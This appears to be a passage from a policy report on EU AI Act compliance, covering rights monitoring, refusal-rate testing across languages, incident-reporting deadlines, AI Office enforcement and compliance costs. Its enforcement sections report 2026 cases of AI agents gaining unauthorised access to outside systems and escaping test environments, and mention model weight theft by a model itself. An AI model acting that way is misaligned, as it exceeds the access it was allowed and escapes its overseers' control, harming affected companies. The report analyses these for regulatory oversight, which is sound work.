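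Supporters of the shorter list also had practical reasons, though the sources here for those reasons are mainly their critics. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups, cites the argument that companies could comply most easily by building on their existing safety frameworks. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that a participant in a drafting workshop wanted lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on new AI. Industry remained dissatisfied. In Creatives Unite's *The AI Code of Practice of The EU Focuses on Transparency*, a representative of the technology trade association CCIA complains that the third draft still lacked legal certainty.

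The most detailed reply is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. It goes through the other laws and finds gaps in each:

- Many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk systems, so the Act requires no rights assessment of them at all. The maker of a high-risk system has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or information, and a flaw in the underlying model may be beyond its reach.
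- The DSA's duty to assess risks to rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- The GDPR does apply to models that contain personal data, but authorities have to decide case by case which models those are.

According to the civil society letter, all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code built on those frameworks would have had the same gap.

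The two sides also read the definition of systemic risk differently. The drafters apparently required a causal link between a risk and the model's advanced capabilities. Their critics answered that wide use of a model is enough, and that recital 110 of the Act expressly mentions harmful bias and threats to privacy. As CDT also points out, developers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so it would be strange if they never had to look for that kind of harm.

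The drafters have the better case on the wording, because the definition says "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and a wide reach satisfies a different part of it. But this condition doesn't rule out discrimination. CDT cites research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it. A prejudice that grows with a model's size is a plausible systemic risk. The research predates current models, so developers would have to repeat the test on their own models.

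Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* that the Commission called the third draft a compromise and said it would judge the final text. The final Code kept the four mandatory risks and the link to advanced capabilities, but made it compulsory to work through the longer list. In Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter, welcomed the result as a "compromise" but worried about how companies and authorities would apply it.

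One of CDT's objections still holds. Outside evaluators test only for the risks the company has identified. If the company drops discrimination from its list at the start, the Code doesn't require independent testing for it.

### Impact assessments and the powers of rights authorities

Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, not model developers, to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. A public hospital that buys a hiring tool will have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain with the same tool will not.

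Before using the system, the hospital describes how and how often the system will be used, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. The hospital also sets out who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act for AI systems. The Omnibus lets the hospital reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire template.

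The hospital knows its applicants but can't inspect the model inside the tool. If the model is less accurate on Romanian CVs than on German ones, the hospital may find out only after rejecting good nurses. The hospital may rely on the tool provider's existing assessment, but the provider may also know little about the model. The model's developer could fill this gap by monitoring the model and sharing the results.

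Under Article 77, in the version published in the Official Journal of the European Union, rights authorities can request any information or documentation created under the Act that they need for their work. These authorities include data protection authorities and equality bodies, which deal with discrimination complaints. They send requests to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated, the rights authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

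The original article covered only high-risk systems in listed uses, and the new wording drops that limit. The change also makes rights bodies depend on how quickly another authority acts, since "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly. It is unclear whether an equality body could obtain a developer's Model Report this way, because market surveillance authorities supervise systems and the report goes to the AI Office. There will be little to request about most high-risk systems until December 2027, when their providers will have to document them.

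### Choosing rights, groups and indicators

None of these rules specifies how a developer should find out whether its model harms people's rights. A workable programme begins by identifying a few rights the product could plausibly affect, the people most exposed, and something the company can count. The table gives examples for a general chatbot.

| Right | People most exposed | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
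| Non-discrimination | Speakers of smaller EU languages, or of Arabic and Ukrainian | Share of harmless requests the chatbot refuses, compared with English |
| Privacy | Private individuals who appear in the training data | Share of extraction attempts that reveal a real address or telephone number |
| Free expression and information | Supporters of lawful but unpopular parties | Difference in refusals between matching requests about each party |
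| Rights of the child | Users who appear to be under 18 | Share of test conversations about self-harm in which the chatbot offers no source of help |

Staff shouldn't choose the groups alone, because they will tend to pick groups whose problems they already know. Samwald and colleagues list surveys, interviews and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups, as ways to gather information about a risk. A refugee advice centre could probably tell a developer within an hour what its clients ask chatbots and which answers have caused trouble.

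### What each method misses

No single method covers all the ways in which a model can affect people.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bias tests with matched requests | Differences caused by a single change, such as a name or a dialect | Problems nobody thought to test, and effects that build up over long conversations |
| Samples of real use | What people ask and how the model responds | People who gave up, business customers whose records the developer can't see, and downloaded copies |
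| Complaints | Unexpected harm to a particular person | People who don't know that AI affected them, or don't know where to complain |
| Outside research | Problems the company overlooked or had no wish to find | The newest versions, and anything that requires internal data |

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite research suggesting that advanced models still discriminate, but covertly. Such a model may therefore give a faultless answer when a tester asks what it thinks of an ethnic group. A better test gives the model the same job application or witness statement in two dialects and compares its judgements.

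Raw complaint numbers can also mislead. Suppose one in 1,000 affected English speakers complains, but only one in 10,000 affected Latvian speakers does, because the complaint form is in English. Ten complaints in each language would mean that 10,000 English speakers and 100,000 Latvian speakers were affected. Complaints are most useful for suggesting what to test. If several people report that the chatbot won't discuss their medicine, a matched test can show how often this happens, and a sample of real use can show how many people ask about their medicine.

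### A refusal gap between two languages

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot refuses harmless requests more often in Latvian than in English. It expects to find a refusal rate of 4 per cent in English and wants to notice a rate of 6 per cent in Latvian. The number of requests it needs in each language is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a risk of 5 per cent. The value of z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real gap and is 0.84 for a chance of 80 per cent. This gives

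n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The required sample grows quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Latvian refusal rate, if English is 4% | Requests needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 8% | 550 |
| 6% | 1,860 |
| 5% | 6,740 |

The formula assumes separate random samples of requests. Translating the same requests into both languages allows a paired comparison, which may need fewer requests. Sending the same request ten times doesn't count as ten requests.

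A developer that compares each of the 23 other official EU languages with English can expect about one false alarm per round even if the chatbot treats every language alike, because 5 per cent of 23 is 1.15. To keep the risk of any false alarm in a round to 5 per cent, it can divide the 5 per cent threshold for each comparison by 23, which raises z₁ to about 3.07 and the sample to about 3,620 requests per language. That makes nearly 87,000 answers across the 24 languages. One person reading 60 answers an hour would need about 1,450 hours, which is most of a working year.

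In this invented case, the chatbot refuses 145 of 3,620 requests in English (4.0 per cent) and 232 of 3,620 in Latvian (6.4 per cent). The gap of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1 point, is large enough to pass the stricter test for 23 languages. If Latvian speakers send a million harmless requests a month, the chatbot refuses about 24,000 more of them than it would at the English rate.

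Treating one language worse than another isn't automatically illegal. The Charter mentions language as a ground of discrimination, but the equality rules that bind companies mostly protect characteristics such as ethnic origin. Under those rules, the worse treatment would have to amount to indirect discrimination against the language's speakers. The developer can still treat the gap as a fault long before a court would find a breach.

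### Thresholds for action and the record

The developer should decide what it will do about a gap before it sees the results, since a team close to a launch date can always find a reason why 2.4 points is acceptable. Its rules might look like this:

- below 1 point, repeat the test in the next round;
- from 1 to 2 points, look for the cause;
- above 2 points, if chance is an unlikely explanation, a named manager has 30 days to fix the problem;
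- above 5 points, hold back the update that caused the gap.

The Latvian result falls under the third rule, even though the true gap could be as small as 1.4 points. The developer could wait until it was almost certain that the true gap exceeded 2 points, but with this sample it would then ignore any measured gap below about 3 points, leaving users exposed to gaps that may be above 2.

Latvian-speaking reviewers read the 232 refusals. In 80 of them, a filter that the developer trained mostly on English text misclassified the names of ordinary medicines as illegal drugs. Correcting this would bring the Latvian rate down to 4.2 per cent. The developer has to confirm the lower rate with new requests, because engineers can easily make a filter accept the 80 known examples without fixing its errors on others.

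The developer also has to test dangerous requests. Otherwise, it might close the gap between Latvian and English refusal rates by weakening the Latvian filter until people could get real help with making drugs. It could also close the gap by refusing more requests in English, which would help nobody.

The record should contain the model version, the requests, the results with their margins, the threshold that applied, the decision and the name of the person who made it. It should also give the reasons of anyone who disagreed. Signatories already have to record their key decisions on systemic risk. If a company kept the same record for risks to rights that it decided not to treat as systemic, it could show the AI Office the basis for that decision.

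### Watching use without reading people's conversations

To learn how a model affects people, a developer has to observe how they use it. But users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views. A developer that read all of this to protect users' rights would intrude on their privacy, and users who suspected it might stop asking sensitive questions. Samwald and colleagues suggest "privacy-preserving logging" as one monitoring method but leave the details to the developer.

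Developers can have software label each conversation by language, topic and outcome, and let staff see only the totals. The software can withhold any total below a minimum, say 50 conversations, so that nobody can recognise a person in a small group. It can also use *differential privacy*, which adds a random number to each total so that an outsider can't work out whether a particular conversation is included.

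Both protections make the results least useful for small groups. Suppose the software examines one conversation in 1,000, and speakers of a minority language have 20,000 conversations a month. The sample will contain about 20 of them, so with a minimum of 50 the language will never appear in the results. Random noise that typically changes a total by about 14 distorts a count of 5,000 by about 0.3 per cent, but a count of 50 by 28 per cent.

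The developer can sample small languages more heavily or combine several months of data, although combining months means it will notice problems later. It can also pay volunteers to share their conversations, with clear consent and the right to withdraw. Volunteers will differ from other users, and people who fear the authorities are the least likely to take part. For such groups, invented requests written with the help of an advice centre are probably a better source than real conversations.

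A developer can easily detect a user's language, but not their ethnic origin, religion or disability. Guessing a user's religion from their questions would create new sensitive data and would often be wrong. Article 4a allows developers to use such data to find bias only under strict conditions, so they should start with matched tests that need no information about real users.

Staff who have to read conversations, for example to investigate a complaint, should work separately from the teams that train the model or sell advertising. The company should log each time they open a conversation, and should delete the copies on a fixed date. An outside auditor can then check the log without reading the conversations.

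### An estimate of staff and money

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many staff this work needs. Samwald and colleagues call for "adequate staffing" and suggest that evaluators have a doctorate, a published test method or about three years of relevant experience.

The estimate below is the author's own, based on assumptions rather than any company's accounts. It covers a developer with one widely used chatbot. The low case is a basic programme for the largest languages, while the high case covers all 24 official EU languages and six others.

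| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 8 | 30 |
| Indicators | 5 | 20 |
| Test rounds a year | 4 | 12 |
| Answers per language and indicator in each round | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost to generate and automatically grade one answer | €0.05 | €0.05 |
| Share of answers that people check, at 60 an hour | 5% | 5% |
| Regional experts per language | 0.5 | 1 |
| Complaints about rights each month, at 30 minutes each | 1,000 | 10,000 |
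| Outside audits a year | 1 at €200,000 | 2 at €1 million each |

A working year has 1,600 hours. Each engineer, lawyer or tester costs the company €250,000 a year, and each regional expert or complaint handler costs €100,000. The numbers of engineers, lawyers and testers are judgements, and the other staff numbers are calculated from the table.

| Function | Low: staff | Low: cost a year | High: staff | High: cost a year |
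|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | 3 | €0.75m | 10 | €2.50m |
| Law | 1 | €0.25m | 5 | €1.25m |
| Testing, including computing | 3 | €0.78m | 12 | €4.44m |
| Regional expertise | 4 | €0.40m | 30 | €3.00m |
| Complaint handling | 4 | €0.40m | 38 | €3.80m |
| Outside audit | – | €0.20m | – | €2.00m |
| Total | 15 | €2.8m | 95 | €17.0m |

In the high case, the programme produces 28.8 million test answers a year. Checking 5 per cent of them takes 24,000 hours, or half of the regional experts' time. The developer could use a language model for more of the checking, but a model that performs poorly in Latvian is also likely to grade Latvian answers poorly.

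Pay and complaints affect the estimate most. If engineers, lawyers and testers cost €500,000 each, which is plausible at a frontier laboratory, the totals rise to about €4.5 million and €23.7 million. If staff can settle a complaint in 15 minutes instead of 30, the high case needs 19 fewer people. The estimate leaves out the cost of fixing the problems the programme finds, which could exceed the cost of finding them.

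Published figures from neighbouring fields allow only a rough comparison. In its 2012 impact assessment for the GDPR, the Commission put the cost of a small data protection impact assessment at about €14,000 and that of a large one at about €149,000. These figures each cover a single assessment of one activity, so they are a better guide to what Article 27 may cost a hospital than to the cost of a developer's monitoring. In their first transparency reports under the DSA, in autumn 2023, TikTok reported 6,125 people moderating content in the EU and X reported 2,294. Even the smaller number is 24 times the staff in the high case, but moderators decide on individual posts, while a monitoring team mostly works with samples.

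The AI Office can better compare companies because each Model Report has to describe the access and other resources that the company gave its internal evaluation teams. If a company treats discrimination as a systemic risk and says it tests for it in 24 languages, the Office can ask how many people read the model's answers and which of those languages they speak.

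## Reporting serious incidents and answering the AI Office

When monitoring uncovers harm that has already happened, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to document the event and report it to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures. The provider must report "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days, but companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines.

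The European Commission points out in its draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), that makers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under that article. One event can trigger both duties. If a hiring tool illegally rejects applicants because of a flaw in the underlying model, the tool's maker reports to a national authority, and the model's developer may have to report to the AI Office.

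### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters to model developers because a model's output often reaches the person harmed through another company's product. If a model outputs a made-up drug dose and a clinic's app gives it to a patient who falls seriously ill, the developer may have to report the incident even though it never dealt with the clinic.

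The Act's list doesn't mention break-ins to computer systems. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights by an outsider or by the model itself. But under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail, so a company could argue that a break-in counts only if it also causes one of the four listed harms, for example by exposing personal data. Failing to report a break-in on that basis would be risky, because the signatories have agreed to read the chapter in light of its purpose, and a company rarely knows in the first few days what an intruder saw.

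Signatories also have to look for incidents. They monitor their own models, review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and users how to report a problem. The Code doesn't require a report for a near miss alone, but the report on a later incident must include any near misses that seem connected to it.

### What the first report contains

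The first report covers seven points, as far as the company knows them:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company states in the report anything it doesn't yet know. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies' lawyers slightly less reluctant about reporting.

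A company can't easily reconstruct these facts afterwards, because the records are often scattered across several systems and may be overwritten before anyone notices the incident. For an AI agent, the log should at least record which model version was running, which tools and accounts the agent could use, what it did, and who approved the task.

### The deadlines on a timeline

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion counts as awareness if it is reasonably likely to be right.

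The best-known case of summer 2026 shows how this works. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The timeline uses invented dates for when OpenAI found out (20 July) and when it resolved the incident (30 September).

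| Date in 2026 | Day | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 0 | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| 22 July | 2 | First report, if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| 25 July | 5 | First report, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 30 July | 10 | First report, if someone died |
| 4 August | 15 | First report, if it seriously harmed health, property or the environment, or breached rules protecting fundamental rights |
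| 22 August and 19 September | 33 and 61 | Intermediate reports, at least every four weeks after a first report on 25 July |
| 30 September | 72 | The company resolves the incident |
| 29 November | 132 | Final report, within 60 days of the resolution |

OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July, a Saturday. The Code specifies business days for some other deadlines but only "days" here, so a company needs someone who can file a report at the weekend. If an incident falls into two categories, it is safer to meet the earlier deadline.

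Developers have twice as long to report a death as to report a cybersecurity breach. This is probably because an attack can spread to other victims within hours, while it may take a week to find out whether a chatbot's advice contributed to a death.

An incident counts as resolved only when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so shutting down the agent is not enough. The company keeps its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

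The main weakness is that the deadline runs from when a company learns its model was involved, so a company with poor logs learns later and gets a later deadline. The duty to follow public reports partly reduces this problem. If OpenAI had matched its logs to Hugging Face's disclosure on the day it appeared, the first report would have been due by 21 July.

Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, are not bound by these deadlines, but the deadlines are an obvious standard for judging "undue delay".

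### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had disclosed a similar case the day before, in which some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both developers had told them about the incidents before making them public, and left open whether they would follow up more formally.

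According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The officials' account contradicts this, although Parliament itself may well have learned of it that way.

A briefing also differs from a formal report. According to the headline of an earlier article linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act. For Anthropic, the public accounts mention only a briefing.

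More cases emerged in September. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the report's date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its deadline. A few days later, researchers published details of a May incident involving OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

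### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which poses a legal difficulty.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two positions, both from a Euronews report, on whether the Act applies when an agent escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company has put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model leaves its test environment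 and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident did affect customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy, since the victim of a break-in suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. It is weaker as a reading of the law, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on where the damage occurs.

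The Commission could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) noted in September that it was unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that an accident is unlikely to meet.

DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, makes a better argument. It points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, had already been released in Europe. The exemption's wording doesn't cover a model on the market, and the provider of such a model has to manage its risks throughout its life. This doesn't settle whether the exemption covers any unreleased model in the same incident. MLex describes the OpenAI models simply as unreleased, so the outcome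 may depend on the facts about each model.

The AI Office could also avoid the dispute by asking how a developer secures and monitors the models it already sells in the EU, and treating an accident in testing as evidence of how good those precautions are. It would then not have to prove that the Act covers the accident itself.

The Commission couldn't yet impose fines in July, so a company fined for late reporting that month would surely argue that it can't be punished retroactively.

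### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but he said they were not so simple. Until then, he had found the AI Office's approach very cooperative.

There were two sets of requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them to Euractiv that week:

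| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 AI companies |
| Subjects | Protection of models against theft by people or AI; access for outside evaluators and use of their advice; monitoring of use after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules; missing training-content summaries |
| Reason for choosing them | The Commission was not already in close dialogue with them | No published summary, or no answer to informal questions about copyright |

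Some reports merge the copyright and safety requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), for instance, links the hacking incidents to the requests sent to more than 30 companies. That figure is for the copyright requests, and the Commission hasn't said how many companies received the safety questions. One company could receive both, since Mätzler mentions additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

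OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their requests later. In mid-September the Commission still wouldn't say whether either had received one, according to Cornelißen. On 9 October Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding information from both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Also on 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

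In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the AI Office didn't believe it had a complete list.

By early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or fines against any model provider, and no company appeared to have published its answers.

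### The AI Office's powers, from questions to fines

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its measures run from the mildest to the most severe:

| Measure | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | It states the purpose and sets a deadline |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
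| Corrective measures | 93 | Require compliance with the documentation and copyright duties, or measures against a systemic risk | For systemic risk, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

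An evaluation can go much deeper than a test through the public interface. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which has applied since 10 August, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that host the model. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. Where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, the Commission can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which stops the developer from learning which weaknesses they are looking for. But companies try to prevent unlogged access to protect their weights, so the two sides will need to agree on other safeguards.

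Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers satisfactory commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model's cyber abilities from unvetted customers until an outside evaluator has tested the safeguards.

A recall works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

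In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls as an option "in extreme cases" and told developers to put their practices in order. No recall has followed. The Commission doesn't have to apply its measures in sequence. In urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It bases these orders on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules.

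For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

because this is more than €15 million. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies and weighs more heavily, since €15 million is 15 per cent of the turnover of a company that earns €100 million. These are ceilings. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and a report filed two days late is unlikely to cost €600 million.

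Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the file on request, but other parties' secrets remain protected. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if the conduct was continuing. Each step in the Commission's investigation interrupts that period.

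*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that failing to answer a request can lead to a fine. In practice, the Commission would apparently send a second request first, according to Euractiv. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine, so a hasty reply is riskier than asking for more time.

### Preparing a reply

By the time a request arrives, the company has usually described the same model in several places. The AI Office may hold its safety framework, Model Report and incident reports, and can read its public summary and copyright policy. The reply should agree with them or explain why it doesn't. Honest documents can still differ:

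| Subject of the question | Earlier documents to check | Common reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Training-content summary, documentation form | One figure counts repeated text, or the company has trained the model further |
| Copyright opt-outs | Copyright policy, crawler logs | The policy describes today's rule, and the logs show last year's |
| Security | Framework, Model Report | The framework describes a planned measure that isn't yet in place |
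| Outside evaluation | Model Report, evaluators' reports | The evaluators tested an earlier version |
| Monitoring of use | Framework, privacy notice | The company can't see how some business customers use the model |

One person should be in charge of the reply, and a named expert should answer each question from the records, not from memory. The expert notes the model version and date to which each answer applies, and separates what the company knows from what it estimates. Someone who didn't write the answers then compares them with the earlier documents. A law firm can send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its accuracy.

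Suppose the AI Office asks a developer which crawlers collected text for a model. The public summary lists one, but while preparing the reply, an engineer finds that a contractor ran a second crawler for six weeks. If the company repeats the summary, its documents will be consistent but wrong. It may already have breached the summary duty, and a false answer would add a second ground for a fine. The company should name both crawlers, state that the summary was incomplete, and attach the corrected version.

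It is better to mark passages containing trade secrets at the same stage and write one sentence on why disclosing each one would harm the company. Stamping every page "confidential" only postpones this work, because in proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can ask the company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to supply a version without the secret parts. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets.

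Finally, the company should archive the reply with its supporting evidence, because the next question may come a year later, after the engineer who found the second crawler has left.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

The AI Office doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced three channels:

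- a complaint tool for any person or organisation, about AI systems that the AI Office supervises;
- a channel for downstream providers, about the developers of the models they use;
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of systems or models.

The first channel covers systems and the second is only for companies that build on a model, so a novelist who thinks a developer ignored an opt-out can use neither. The novelist can still write to the AI Office, but the formal routes are the developer's own complaint contact, if it has signed the Code's copyright chapter, and a national court. This gap is odd because the copyright policy and the training-content summary exist largely for people in the novelist's position.

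A downstream provider that complains has to explain which rule the developer broke and give the relevant facts. For example, a software firm that has asked three times for the information Annex XII requires, and received only a marketing brochure, should attach its requests, the replies and a list of what is missing. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may be able to read what the firm submitted, under strict conditions. A small firm that depends on one supplier may therefore hesitate to complain.

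Whistleblowers could matter most for incidents that a company never reports. An engineer may know that an agent gained access to an outside system and that the company decided the event wasn't serious. The AI Office promises to keep confidential what it receives through all three channels.

A simple majority of the Scientific Panel's members can also send the Commission an alert about a model, which allows the AI Office to request information, evaluate the model and require measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes if all take part. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor new models. Its experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

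### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of that unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act.

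If 15 companies have models with systemic risk, 40 people is fewer than three per company. In the high case of the earlier estimate, a single developer would employ 95 people to monitor fundamental rights.

Staff numbers are only part of the problem. The drafters pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited specialists from leading laboratories by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. They thought the EU would lose such people unless it changed its recruitment rules. They also observed that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following where the technology was heading.

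The AI Office can extend its capacity by appointing outside experts for evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI by September. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. Formal requests also shift much of the work to the companies, which have to find and explain the evidence.

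Reading the answers is manageable. If 30 companies each sent 500 pages and one official read 20 pages an hour, reading them all would take 750 hours, less than half a working year. Checking whether the answers are true takes far longer, because someone has to compare them with logs, rerun tests or examine the model. The civil society groups that want the EU to verify companies' claims directly also want it to use all its enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. If the AI Office can't verify answers, it will find it much harder to punish a company for answering falsely than for failing to answer.

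## What compliance costs and how it may change business models

No reliable figure exists for what the AI Act costs companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis behind the AI Omnibus. Most of the Act did not yet apply when officials wrote the document in November 2025, so the published figures are forecasts. Most of them concern high-risk systems rather than models.

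No large developer appears to have published its compliance costs, with or without the Code of Practice. The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden", as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When Meta refused to sign, it complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that go beyond the Act, according to a statement quoted by Mondaq, but it gave no cost figure.

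### Estimates for systems and for models

Two compliance cost figures for high-risk systems recur in papers such as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces them to Laurer and colleagues (2021) and Koh and colleagues (2024). *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* adds an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office. For general-purpose models, the main source is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a policy research group that wanted stricter rules.

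| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's impact assessment | 2021 | Provider of a high-risk system that already follows standard business procedures | About €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases |
| Laurer and colleagues | 2021 | An AI system | Up to 17% of its total cost |
| Koh and colleagues | 2024 | Some types of AI system | Up to €400,000 |
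| German Federal Statistical Office | 2024 | A high-risk system | About $600,000 at the start, then $100,000 a year |
| The Future Society | 2023 | General-purpose models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations | About €0.8–1.4 million per model |

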